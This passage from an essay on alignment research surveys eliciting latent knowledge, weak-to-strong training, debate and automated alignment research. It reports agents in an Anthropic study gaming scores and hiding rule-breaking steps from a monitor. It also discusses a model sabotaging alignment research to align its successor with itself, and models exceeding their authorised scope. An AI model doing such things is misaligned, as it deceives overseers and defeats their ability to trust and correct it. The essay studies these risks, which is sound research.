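where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Both reporters make no errors on the labelled questions, so the one with the smaller penalty wins.

The penalty could be for complexity. A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator only needs to encode where the predictor stores a few facts. If the simulator takes 10 million parameters and the translator takes 1 million, the penalty favours the translator. But a bigger predictor may represent the world in terms further from human concepts, so that translating it takes 50 million parameters. The simulator still takes 10 million, because human reasoning hasn't changed, so the penalty now favours the simulator.

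A penalty for slowness runs into a similar problem. The translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out, but in a network of 10¹³ facts, a lookup could take longer than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less conclusive, because some reasoning that people can do in principle is extremely hard to compute, and a clever set of training questions might force a simulator to do it.

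They also considered penalising reporters that rely on the last stages of the predictor's calculations. A translator can answer once the predictor has calculated where the diamond is, while a simulator normally needs the finished video. But suppose a thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever and decides later whether to steal it. Once he has rigged the camera, the predictor can calculate that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it will be. A reporter that answers "safe" at that point relies on earlier calculations than an honest one does, so the penalty favours it.

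In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for new strategies. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required a winning strategy to handle every counterexample described so far, so a prize didn't mean the strategy solved the problem. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. ARC sorted about 90 per cent of the proposals into families and gave counterexamples to them.

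One winner proposed that a reporter's answers should change only slightly when the world changes slightly. In a series of cases, a thief puts up the picture in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. At that point the simulator's answer jumps from "gone" to "present", although almost nothing about the theft has changed. ARC replied that a small change inside the predictor can represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, for example, adding the word "not" reverses one of them, and an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

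Other winners wanted to reward a reporter if its answers helped another AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could hide a code in its answers to questions that people can't check. If the other system learned to read the code, the answers would help it even though they were false.

### The worst-case standard

ARC wants a strategy that works however the predictor thinks, even in ways that are unlikely to arise, and that uses only a little more computation than ordinary training. Christiano and colleagues defend this worst-case standard by arguing that a method that works for human-level systems could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. The standard also lets researchers test many ideas on paper before anyone builds the systems. When the group published the problem, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case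 solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent.

The objection is that this standard can reject a method that would work on every system anyone builds. Christiano and colleagues write that optimists seem to hope either that training on easy questions will produce honest answers to hard ones, or that debate and similar methods will work long enough for weaker AI systems to help find a better solution. A commenter on ARC's later *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* made a related complaint. The commenter liked many of the ideas but wanted a less ambitious version that would test and improve particular assumptions instead of aiming at a universal theory. A member of ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of the agenda since work on it began.

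The critics are right that a counterexample shows only that a strategy could fail, so ARC's long list of counterexamples is weaker evidence for Harth's claim than it would be if each case were likely. But developers who rely on a strategy working in practice need some way to tell whether it worked. They can't tell from the answers, because the two reporters give the same answers to every question that people can check.

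### Learning from a weaker teacher

Researchers at OpenAI looked for experimental evidence on how models generalise from poor labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct answers. They measured success by

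share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is that of the strong model trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling 90, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that only copies its teacher recovers nothing.

The students almost always did better than their teachers. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. With the smallest teacher, it recovered about 25 per cent. Burns and colleagues raised that 25 per cent to nearly 80 by adding a term to the loss that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the teacher's.

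The results were worse on the task closest to alignment, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, where the students usually recovered only about 10 per cent. On chess puzzles, the smallest teachers were almost no help to the strongest students. Training a chain of models, each taught by a slightly weaker one, worked better there, but it helped only a little on the language questions and not at all on the ChatGPT answers.

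Part of the improvement depends on imperfect training. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student trained to match its teacher would copy it exactly and do no better. Their experiments showed the start of this, as students with much weaker teachers often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the teachers' mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reached a similar conclusion in theory, finding that the main limits are the teacher's quality and the training objective, and that too much training fits the student to the teacher's errors. The objective therefore still favours the human simulator, and the good results come from stopping training well before the objective's optimum.

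Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, which is encouraging. But GPT-4 may have learned little about how a small language model goes wrong, whereas a future system will have read a great deal about how people think. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make human errors easier to imitate. They also point out that their models had learned from text by people who could already do the tasks well. A superhuman system would have no examples of superhuman work to learn from, so its knowledge could be harder to draw out.

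### Recent work on honest reporting

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, stated ARC's informal problem mathematically. They call an answer honest if it is the one the system considers most probable, and truthful if it is correct. A weather system with no record of sunshine can honestly report its best guess and still be wrong. They proved that, under suitable conditions, the honest answers of a sufficiently capable and well-informed system are always true, so rewarding true answers can encourage honesty.

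They then considered a system that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. If the engineer makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally in all conditions will repeat those mistakes, and so will be dishonest. Suppose instead that all her training labels are correct, but some harder programs would fool her. If the training method selects arbitrarily among systems that do equally well on the training examples, it may produce one that predicts her opinion instead of reporting its own.

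Friedl and colleagues showed that this kind of training can't guarantee honesty, but it might still produce an honest system, so their title overstates the result. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that favour some systems for how they work internally, as ARC's penalties were meant to do. On the other hand, the proof assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables, which rules out ontology mismatch. Even this easier version of ARC's problem therefore has no guaranteed solution through feedback on answers alone, and Friedl and colleagues don't propose another solution.

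Other researchers try to read a model's knowledge from inside the network. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models gave wrong answers but a probe, a simple formula applied to the network's internal values, could recover the right ones. The paper instead trains a second persona within the model to reveal what the model knows, on the theory that a model can use its own internal state better than an outside decoder can. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells the model during training how good the oversight is, which ranges from poor to better. After training, the developers ask the model to answer as if for an ideal evaluator.

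These methods could be useful without meeting ARC's standard. Researchers can only check that a probe or a persona works on questions whose answers they already know, and on those questions the truth usually matches an informed person's opinion. A model asked to imagine an ideal evaluator could instead imagine a very careful human, who would still believe the picture of the diamond.

### ARC's later programme

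As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a worst-case solution. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved on to the more basic question of how to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. After the contest, ARC described a mathematical problem as central to its approach. The problem is how to make precise the habit of treating two things as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise.

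*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's view of the Alignment Research Center's programme, illustrates the idea with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Suppose we want to know what share of them have an even number of prime factors, and 520 of the 1,000 we check do. An ordinary survey would estimate 52 per cent. ARC's kind of estimate, which it calls mechanistic, starts from a reason to expect half and treats the numbers as unrelated. It therefore applies the 1,000 results only to the numbers checked and still expects half of the rest to qualify, which gives about 50.000002 per cent.

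The same caution matters for a model that behaves well whenever anyone tests it. Tests would suggest that it is safe, but a mechanistic estimate does not depend on untested behaviour resembling tested behaviour. ARC hopes to estimate from a model's parameters how often it would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model to make that estimate small. Because the objective would include this estimate, it could penalise behaviour that has never occurred in training.

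So far, ARC has a method for estimating the average output of simple networks with random parameters that is more efficient than running them on many inputs. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that random ones lack. The researcher writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He also considers the most neglected part of the programme to be the question of what to align a model to, which anyone defining an objective has to answer.

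The ARC idea closest to the vault problem is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would check whether a result looks good for the usual reason. The diamond normally appears on camera because it is in the room, so if it appears because someone put a picture of it in front of the camera, that should count as an anomaly. But the researcher says nobody has managed to turn this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

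Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives it about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He is fairly confident that every neural network's behaviour has an explanation, but less than 50 per cent confident that finding these explanations will be practical. In the comments, he says that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

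A commenter there asked how an explanation would reveal that a model had stopped trying to do its job. Christiano replied that the method would never report what a model was trying to do. Developers could instead ask how likely they were to find something horribly wrong if they investigated, and the estimate should jump when the model began an attempt to take over. But if the attempt would also fool the investigators, the estimate could stay low. Christiano suggests asking what they would find if they shut down all the AI systems at the most revealing moment and investigated thoroughly. He thinks this would achieve most of what ARC wants, but that a complete answer would need a way to ask about the causes of what people observe, not only the observations.

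## Whether testing, retained control and more time remove the difficulty

Harth thinks his claim would remain a problem even if AI development went much better than Bostrom feared. He asks readers to suppose three things:

- Progress is gradual all the way, and developers can test everything before they use it.
- People will probably keep control of AI systems, and be able to switch them off, for a while after the systems surpass them.
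- AI will take at least another 50 years to exceed human abilities across a broad set of tasks.

Harth argues that the only way to build an outer-aligned system is to build one, and that people can't do that if they don't know how. A reader complained under the post that this doesn't explain why easier conditions fail to help. The complaint is fair, because the argument applies to every unsolved problem, including those people later solved by trial and error. In 1900 nobody knew how to build a powered aeroplane, but people learned by testing designs that failed.

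Someone who accepts Harth's claim might conclude that nobody yet has a suitable training procedure, that the lack of one is dangerous, or that nobody will find one in time. The assumptions don't affect the first conclusion, because they describe how AI develops and not what anyone knows about training. They weaken the other two to a degree that depends on whether developers can recognise their failures.

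### What the assumptions change

If progress is gradual, with each system only slightly more capable than the last, developers will probably see a new kind of fault in a mild form first and can learn from it. Bostrom worried about a faster change, in which a system rises far above human ability before anyone can react.

The assumption that developers can test everything is ambiguous. If they had a quick test that always distinguished good behaviour from bad, they could use its results as the training objective, and Harth's claim would be false. He must therefore mean only that they can run every test they know how to run. On this reading, a test of an economic plan is no more reliable than the judge who evaluates the plan.

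If people kept control of a system, they could reverse its failures. In the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the main safety challenge "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can safely test a system only where bad behaviour would do limited harm. They then rely on it to behave well where it could take control from people, and if it does take control, they can't try again. As long as people can reliably switch a system off, it has few opportunities to take control, so developers can let it fail, find out why and retrain it.

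But Harth assumes that control lasts only for a while. Carlsmith points out that safe tests become scarcer as systems become more capable. If a system were good enough at manipulation, even a long conversation with a tester could be dangerous. People also need to know when to use the off switch. They might follow a system's harmful economic advice for years because its forecasts made every alternative look worse.

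Fifty more years would remove the urgency and give researchers time to look for better procedures. Developers could also wait for some results that normally arrive too late for training. If an economic decision takes five years to evaluate, they could complete ten rounds of making decisions, observing the results and retraining the system. They could try many decisions in each round, but ten rounds are very few compared with the thousands of updates in ordinary training, and the measured results would still leave out some of what people value. Forecasts in 2026 put the first general AI system much less than fifty years away. The median forecast on the website Metaculus is October 2032. Among experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median is 2050 if such a system arrives this century.

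### Faults that people can and can't recognise

OpenAI relied on both testing and control in 2026. According to its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, the company paused a large training run, introduced new safety and security requirements, and restarted the run on 28 August. It continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. In September it shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra stayed within scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that improvement did not ensure that the next version would do so reliably.

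Testers can catch this kind of fault because they know what a model has permission to do and can check what it did. Trial and error works less well for faults that people don't recognise. Suppose a system has 100 faults, and people would recognise 90 of them if they saw them. Each round of testing and retraining removes half of the recognisable faults that remain:

| Rounds of testing and retraining | Recognisable faults left | All faults left |
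|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 11 | 21 |
| 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 12 | 0 | 10 |

After six rounds of testing, the system looks almost perfect to its testers, and six more rounds make little difference. Keeping control of the system makes the rounds safer, and extra years allow more of them, but neither removes the last ten faults. A developer who plans to repair the objective whenever it fails is relying on her own judgement to notice the failures, so she will not repair those she cannot recognise.

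The example assumes that visible and hidden faults are unrelated. If they have a common cause, repairing the visible ones may also remove some of the hidden ones. But training could instead replace visible faults with hidden ones, since that would improve the test results too.

People can recognise some terrible results without an expert's help, such as a system killing someone or emptying a bank account. Harth's assumptions help most with these harms, provided the harms first appear on a small scale while people can still respond. The assumptions help less with harm that develops slowly or that the system can conceal.

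Hubinger made a related argument in November 2025 in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he adapted from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic. He thinks that most current models are fairly well aligned. He would expect developers to succeed if they only had to train away faults they could easily detect, a task he compares to building a steam engine. He thinks the real problem could still be as hard as the Apollo programme, because developers have so far met only the easy version.

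People can still work out what current models are doing by reading records of their behaviour, although help from other models saves time when the records are long. The misaligned models found so far have also been easy to identify, because they often write down their bad reasoning and testers can bring out the behaviour with invented scenarios. People could check the reward hacking that METR found in 2026 in the same way. Success in correcting such faults is therefore weak evidence that developers could correct faults they can't see.

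Hubinger suggests making testing more useful by deliberately building a model with a particular fault, then checking whether researchers' methods find or remove it. Because the researchers created the fault, they know what their methods should find. Hubinger expects such experiments to provide the strongest evidence for a training procedure whose results people can't check directly. That evidence would apply to other models only if their faults resembled the ones researchers had built.

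### Using each model to align the next

A commenter who disagreed with Hubinger argued that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from their failures, as engineers learn when a bridge falls down. The commenter thought that new models cost so much and improve so steadily that none will suddenly be able to overpower everyone else.

The commenter proposes starting with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and using each aligned model to help align a slightly more capable one. For most of its training, each new model would be weaker than its supervisor, so the supervisor could shape the new model's values before it became difficult to supervise.

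If every step worked, the whole chain would be a scalable training procedure. Gradual progress would then both give people warning and keep each step small enough for the previous model to judge the next. But developers would still have to specify how the weaker model judges the stronger one, which is the problem that amplification and debate are meant to solve.

The proposal has some experimental support. The commenter cites a study in which people with little expertise used AI help to supervise a stronger model, but accepts that a proper test may not be possible until superhuman models exist. Burns and colleagues had each model in a chain teach a slightly stronger one, with mixed results.

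Hubinger replied that this is the main hope and has a reasonable chance of working. He worries that a misaligned model could sabotage the research and align its successor with itself instead of with people. The model wouldn't need to be able to take over the world itself, because it could leave that to a more capable successor. The sabotage could be as simple as reversing the sign of some experimental results. He added that Anthropic still relies heavily on people to find alignment problems.

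He also thinks that AI ability grows exponentially, so the gap between one model and the next will widen. Another commenter asked what units he was using. If successive models can complete tasks that take a person 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, the gap grows from 1 hour to 4, but each model can still handle tasks twice as long as the last one. The commenter argued that progress has been roughly linear on scales based on benchmark scores. None of these scales directly measures how many of a new model's mistakes the old model can catch, which matters more for the proposal.

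To see why, suppose each step has a 95 per cent chance of producing a model as trustworthy as the last, and one undetected failure ruins all the later steps. Developers test each new model and repeat the step if they find a failure. If the tests never reject a good model, the chance of success over ten steps is:

| Share of failures that tests catch | Chance that all ten steps succeed |
|---|---|
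| None | 60% |
| 20% | 66% |
| 90% | 95% |

Developers who retain control can discard a bad model and try again. This makes the chain much safer if their tests are good, but makes little difference if the tests are poor.

Carlsmith also suggests that developers evaluate a model with a slightly weaker one they already trust. They could run many copies of the evaluator, as in amplification. He doubts that this will work when the gap in ability is large, and asks whether a huge team of average online workers could evaluate research in string theory.

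When people can't evaluate a system's work, they have to rely on evidence about how it produced the work, such as its reasoning. Carlsmith is especially worried that developers might not notice when their evaluations stop working, because they would then train the system to behave badly. He adds that this need not be catastrophic. A system rewarded for cheating on tasks won't necessarily try to take over the world, although nobody knows how much bad training is safe.

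### Automated alignment research

In an earlier essay in the series, Carlsmith argues that people should first try to build AI systems that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and the systems could do much of the remaining research far faster than people.

Carlsmith would start with research that people can check through experiments or formal proofs. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because people judge it mainly by thinking about the arguments, and experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Automated researchers could use experiments to develop better evaluation methods, which might help people judge the conceptual work. He warns that the plan could still fail because of sabotage or too little data, time or money.

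Anthropic has begun to automate the kind of research that is easier to check. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave agents ten other problems, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs).

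For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and described each one in writing before seeing its results. They then trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program tested it on three to five benchmarks.

On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these results, so a method that made no progress on even a single benchmark scored zero overall. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They also kept one benchmark secret from the agents, to check whether the improvements were real.

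For all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The methods they selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. So their success depended partly on people having already found several good ways to measure each fault.

In its summary of the study, Anthropic says that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the problem. For deception they closed 85 per cent on average, while methods from six human researchers averaged 20 per cent. That comparison favours the agents, because the people had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score came from the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method for deception did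 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, a much smaller difference.

Another of the experiments resembles the plan to have weaker models align stronger ones. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours looking for ways to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best method closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8, and used only about 2,400 training examples. However, existing tests measured the results, so the experiment doesn't show that a weaker model can judge a stronger one when no such tests exist.

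Chen and colleagues also used a model to monitor 1,601 records of the agents' work, and it found cheating in 39 (2.4 per cent). Some agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance, and others hid steps that broke the rules. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

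Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because researchers can measure success on them. They contrast these problems with scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, which are harder to supervise and more relevant to Harth's claim. Hubinger supports automating research on the hardest parts of alignment but thinks people must continue to work on them too. Otherwise they won't know what to ask the automated researchers to do or how to judge the results. Developers may also need to solve some of these hard problems before they can trust the automated researchers. Hubinger also worries that a race between developers would leave too little time, but this would matter much less if Harth's fifty years were available.

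In May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could produce convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessments, even if no model tried to sabotage it. Many alignment tasks have no clear standard of success, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed, so people would miss some of the errors. People could also combine correct results in a way that made them overconfident.

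For example, people might treat five studies by the same model as independent, although a shared blind spot could affect all five, just as it can affect all the votes when copies of a model vote in amplification. With more time, they could repeat the studies using other models and methods, which would reduce this risk if those didn't share the blind spot.

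## What the history of proposed schemes proves

Harth bases his claim mainly on how long people took to produce a formal training scheme with no obvious misalignment. But failures that share a cause are weaker evidence of difficulty than the same number of independent failures, and a long search is weak evidence if hardly anyone took part in it.

### How far failure should change the odds

Suppose someone starts at even odds that the problem is hard. If it is hard, there is a 95 per cent chance that nobody would have found an aligned and competitive scheme by now. Let F be the chance of the same failure if the problem is easier. Given that nobody has found one, the probability that the problem is hard is

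0.95 / (0.95 + F).

If few people have worked on the problem, even an easier problem could well remain unsolved. With F at 60 per cent, the probability rises only from 50 to 61 per cent. If many capable people had tried many different ideas, F might be 20 per cent, and the probability would rise to 83 per cent. The 95 per cent figure matters much less, because raising it to 100 changes either result by less than two percentage points.

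The result also depends on the starting point. With F at 60 per cent, someone who began at 20 per cent ends at 28, and someone who began at 80 ends at 86, so most of their disagreement remains. The history gives the claim only weak support unless Harth has a reason to think that people would probably have solved an easier problem by now.

### The record since 2004

In the table, "shown misaligned" means that the best-scoring behaviour is known to be bad under realistic conditions.

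| What was proposed | Strongest known objection | Standing now |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition (2004) | It describes a goal but no steps for training a system to pursue it | Open |
| Value learning, as Bostrom described it (2014) | It has no rule for what counts as evidence about the right values | Open |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (2016) | Behaviour alone can't separate preferences from mistakes | Sound if the assumed model of human behaviour is right |
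| Reinforcement learning from human comparisons (2017) | It rewards false answers that the judge believes | Shown misaligned when the model can predict the judge's mistakes |
| Iterated amplification (2018) | Copies share blind spots, and convincing falsehoods can spread among them | Open |
| Debate (2018) | Neither debater may be able to find the flaw in a long argument | Sound if the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge is reliable |
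| Recursive reward modelling (2018) | The agent gains from mistakes that the judge's helpers miss | Open |
| A reporter for latent knowledge (2021) | A reporter that predicts human beliefs can score just as well | Open |
| A judge model with written principles (2022) | The judge may know the values but lack the facts | Shown misaligned when the judge makes serious, predictable mistakes |
| Weak-to-strong training (2023) | The best-scoring student copies its teacher's mistakes | Shown misaligned at the optimum, though stopping early can help |
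| Doubly efficient debate (2023) | Many questions have no complete argument that people can check | Sound if such an argument exists and human judgements are right on average |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | It can reject true claims that rest on fragile arguments | Sound on average for stable arguments |
| Debate with a fragility test (2026) | It also rejects such claims, and it trusts the final human judgement | Sound on each question for stable arguments |

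Three of the thirteen schemes have been shown to be misaligned, five are open, and five are sound under stated assumptions. None is known to be aligned without such assumptions. Four of the five sound schemes are forms of debate, so most of the positive results come from one line of research.

The record is also shorter than its dates suggest. Nearly all attempts at a procedure that a team could run come from 2016 or later, and Harth wrote in 2020, only a few years later.

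### Eleven proposals with shared parts

In 2020 Hubinger compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. He judged each one on outer alignment, inner alignment and the two kinds of competitiveness, and his verdicts on outer alignment fall into three groups:

| Verdict on the objective | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Aligned if HCH is aligned | Two versions of imitative amplification, and two schemes that add reinforcement learning to amplification, provided that training finally favours imitation |
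| Open or hard to determine | Approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling, debate, narrow reward modelling, and reinforcement learning in an environment that rewards cooperation |
| Probably not aligned | Microscope AI, in which people study what a predictive model has learned and make the decisions themselves, and STEM AI, which learns only science, engineering and mathematics |

He did not call any of the eleven proposals outright aligned. His two negative verdicts apply to perfect training, under which he thought a model might develop goals that conflict with people's. He allowed that this might never happen in practice, so even these two proposals could produce safe systems.

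Five of the eleven proposals use amplification, one uses recursive reward modelling and one uses debate. All seven rely on people being able to judge hard questions with a model's help, so all seven are at risk if people can't. Hubinger said that a fuller list would mostly have added new combinations of the same parts. He also thought that researchers had not really explored the range of possible approaches.

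To see how much this matters, suppose all eleven had failed, and that each independent attempt at an easier problem has a 20 per cent chance of success. Eleven independent attempts would all fail with probability 0.8¹¹, or about 9 per cent. If the seven related proposals count as one attempt, only five attempts remain, and they would all fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Starting from even odds, and assuming that every attempt at a hard problem fails, eleven independent failures make it 92 per cent likely that the problem is hard, while five make it 75 per cent likely. Microscope AI and STEM AI face much the same objection, and counting those two as one attempt leaves four and lowers the probability to 71 per cent.

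Even that is too high for Hubinger's list, because most of the proposals on it had not failed. Counting seven of them as one is also wrong if some could succeed where others fail. Imitation, for example, removes the incentive to flatter a judge, while approval does not. The number of independent attempts is between five and eleven, probably close to five.

### The size of the effort

In 2025 roughly 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety at organisations known for it, up from about 300 in 2022. Of the 70 organisations counted in 2025, only 11 existed before 2018, when amplification and debate appeared. These numbers are rough and based largely on organisations' websites. They leave out many academics, and a member of one university centre said it had about 18 such researchers, compared with 10 in the estimate.

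The field grew by about 21 per cent a year. If it had always grown at that rate, about three-fifths of all the work up to 2025 would have taken place after 2020. The years since Harth's post would then be better evidence of how hard the problem is than the longer period before it.

Most of these people weren't looking for a better training objective. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists six publications on debate and four on weak-to-strong generalisation for the year, compared with 44 on sparse coding, a method of splitting a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The accompanying website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), estimates that 2 to 20 people work full-time on weak-to-strong generalisation and 20 to 40 on extracting latent knowledge. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and a commenter reported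 that one section contained invented titles. The exact numbers are therefore unreliable, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the field to have been crowded.

The best evidence for a larger effort comes from the AI companies. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on adjusting models after their initial training. The companies have strong commercial reasons to want a better objective, so their failure to find one should carry some weight. But they mostly need to improve models whose work people can still check, which is the easier version of the problem.

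F therefore seems closer to 60 per cent than to 20. If F were 50 per cent, the probability that the problem is hard would be 66 per cent, so the history supports Harth's claim but is far from proving it. This could change if AI agents take over much of the research, because if thousands of serious attempts of different kinds also failed, the problem would be much more likely to be hard.

### Repeated failure or narrower objections

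People who accept every row of the table of schemes can still disagree about the trend. One interpretation is that more than twenty years of proposals have produced no scheme that works without strong assumptions. Pfau, who works on the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, takes a view close to this in his talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*. He describes existing methods as "inadequate for scalable oversight, even ignoring deceptive alignment" and adds that researchers lack good enough objectives for supervising some tasks. This is nearly Harth's claim, although Pfau works on debate and wants it to succeed.

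The other sees objections that each rule out less than the one before. In 2020, hidden flaws threatened debate on almost any long argument. By 2023 there was a version of debate for arguments that someone can write out in full, and by 2025 one for stable arguments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) goes further with the scheme in the table's last row. Its guarantee holds for every question, while the 2025 guarantee held on average over many questions. Each debater also does best by being honest whatever the other does, whereas in the 2025 scheme an honest critic's best strategy could depend on how its opponent lied.

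The new rules let the critic object that an argument is too fragile. Suppose a conclusion is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and a debater says that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 are false examples. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding a false example, without knowing which ones are false. If the debater had named only 50 papers, a single false one would overturn the conclusion, and the critic might have to check them all. The debater loses for relying on such a fragile argument, even if all 50 papers are sound.

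If an argument is divided in this way three times, it produces 99³, or about 970,000, small claims. The critic has at least a (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, chance of reaching a false one. About 190 debates, each ending in a single human judgement, are enough to catch a lie with 95 per cent probability.

Li and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the number of human answers needed. If every step is this fragile and the small claims are all different, a method that can use human judgement only by asking people questions needs at least 58 answers to be right 95 per cent of the time. More generally, whatever the rules of debate, the number of answers needed grows as ρᵈ, where ρ measures the fragility of each step and d is the number of times the argument divides.

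This is stronger evidence of difficulty than a failed search, because it does not depend on how many people have tried. But it covers only one family of methods. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires a different way of using human judgement. They doubt that anyone could read the process behind a person's judgement the way one reads a program's code, though they leave other possibilities open.

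The objections to debate have therefore narrowed, but the main doubts about amplification and recursive reward modelling are still those of 2018. Nearly every scheme in the table also lets a model exploit mistakes that people make consistently. The proof for the 2026 scheme assumes that the final human judgement is correct, so this problem remains as it was when developers first trained models on human approval.

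Some new objections are broader than the old ones. Researchers who develop theories of debate usually start from a problem of known difficulty and ask what a judge could verify. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should centre on learning instead. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, seems to solve a problem that is extremely hard in general, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. Debaters may be unable to support such an answer with an argument that a judge could follow, so the existing theorems may cover less of the problem than their steady improvement suggests.

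Debate has begun to influence practice. Li and colleagues point to large-scale training for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism, though mathematics is a favourable case for debate.

### Evidence and possible counterexamples

Harth treats the long wait for amplification and debate as evidence that the problem is hard. But if either one works, it is the kind of scheme he says is hard to define, so he must also count its discovery against his claim.

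Suppose that, given that nobody had yet shown a scheme to be aligned, schemes this promising had a 50 per cent chance of appearing by 2020 if the problem was hard and a 75 per cent chance if it was easier. Their appearance would then lower the probability that the problem is hard from 61 per cent to 51, almost back to where it began. The 50 and 75 per cent figures are guesses, and someone who thinks that promising schemes are common even for hopeless problems would choose figures closer together. The schemes' appearance would then make little difference to the probability, but it would also give Harth less reason to be excited about them.

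If someone showed that the original form of amplification was aligned and competitive, that would count heavily against the claim that a suitable procedure is hard to define. A few researchers would have defined one by 2018, and the slow part would have been checking it. If instead debate succeeds after several more revisions, the claim will look better, because each revision so far has taken years and has changed the procedure itself.

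## Whether outer misalignment is the central difficulty

Even if debate or some other scheme gave developers an aligned objective, they might still fail to build a safe system, because a model can score well in training while learning to pursue something else. Some researchers also think developers could build a safe system without an aligned objective, which would mean the search for one has been a mistake.

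### Rewards as a chisel

Alex Turner argues against the search in his 2022 essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. He objects to what he calls robust grading, the attempt to score plans so accurately that even a superintelligence looking for the highest score would find only good plans.

Suppose designers want a system that makes diamonds. They score each plan by how many diamonds a very clever person expects it to produce, and they succeed in building a system whose only goal is to maximize this score. Turner points out that making diamonds is not this system's goal. If one plan would produce a million diamonds, and another would produce none but trick the person into expecting a billion, the system would choose the second. The designers then have to stop a superintelligence they built to raise the score from exploiting the score's flaws.

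A system that cared about diamonds would have no reason to use the trick. It would still estimate what its plans would achieve, but only in order to get diamonds. Similarly, someone who wants a fun evening chooses the plan that sounds best to her, but doesn't look for one that sounds wonderful and turns out dull.

Turner thinks training might produce a system of this second kind because of how rewards work. When an action earns a reward, the update rule strengthens the computations that led to the action, but it doesn't make the reward the model's goal. He compares the reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it treats for lifting its front paws. She doesn't care about lifted paws, but the treats move the dog toward standing.

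Turner also argues from human psychology. The brain has circuits that reward certain experiences and so shape what people learn, but people don't devote their lives to triggering those circuits. For example, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't doing it to trigger them. Human values therefore arose without anyone designing a perfect reward or making a mind that pursued only that reward, and he thinks developers should study how this happened.

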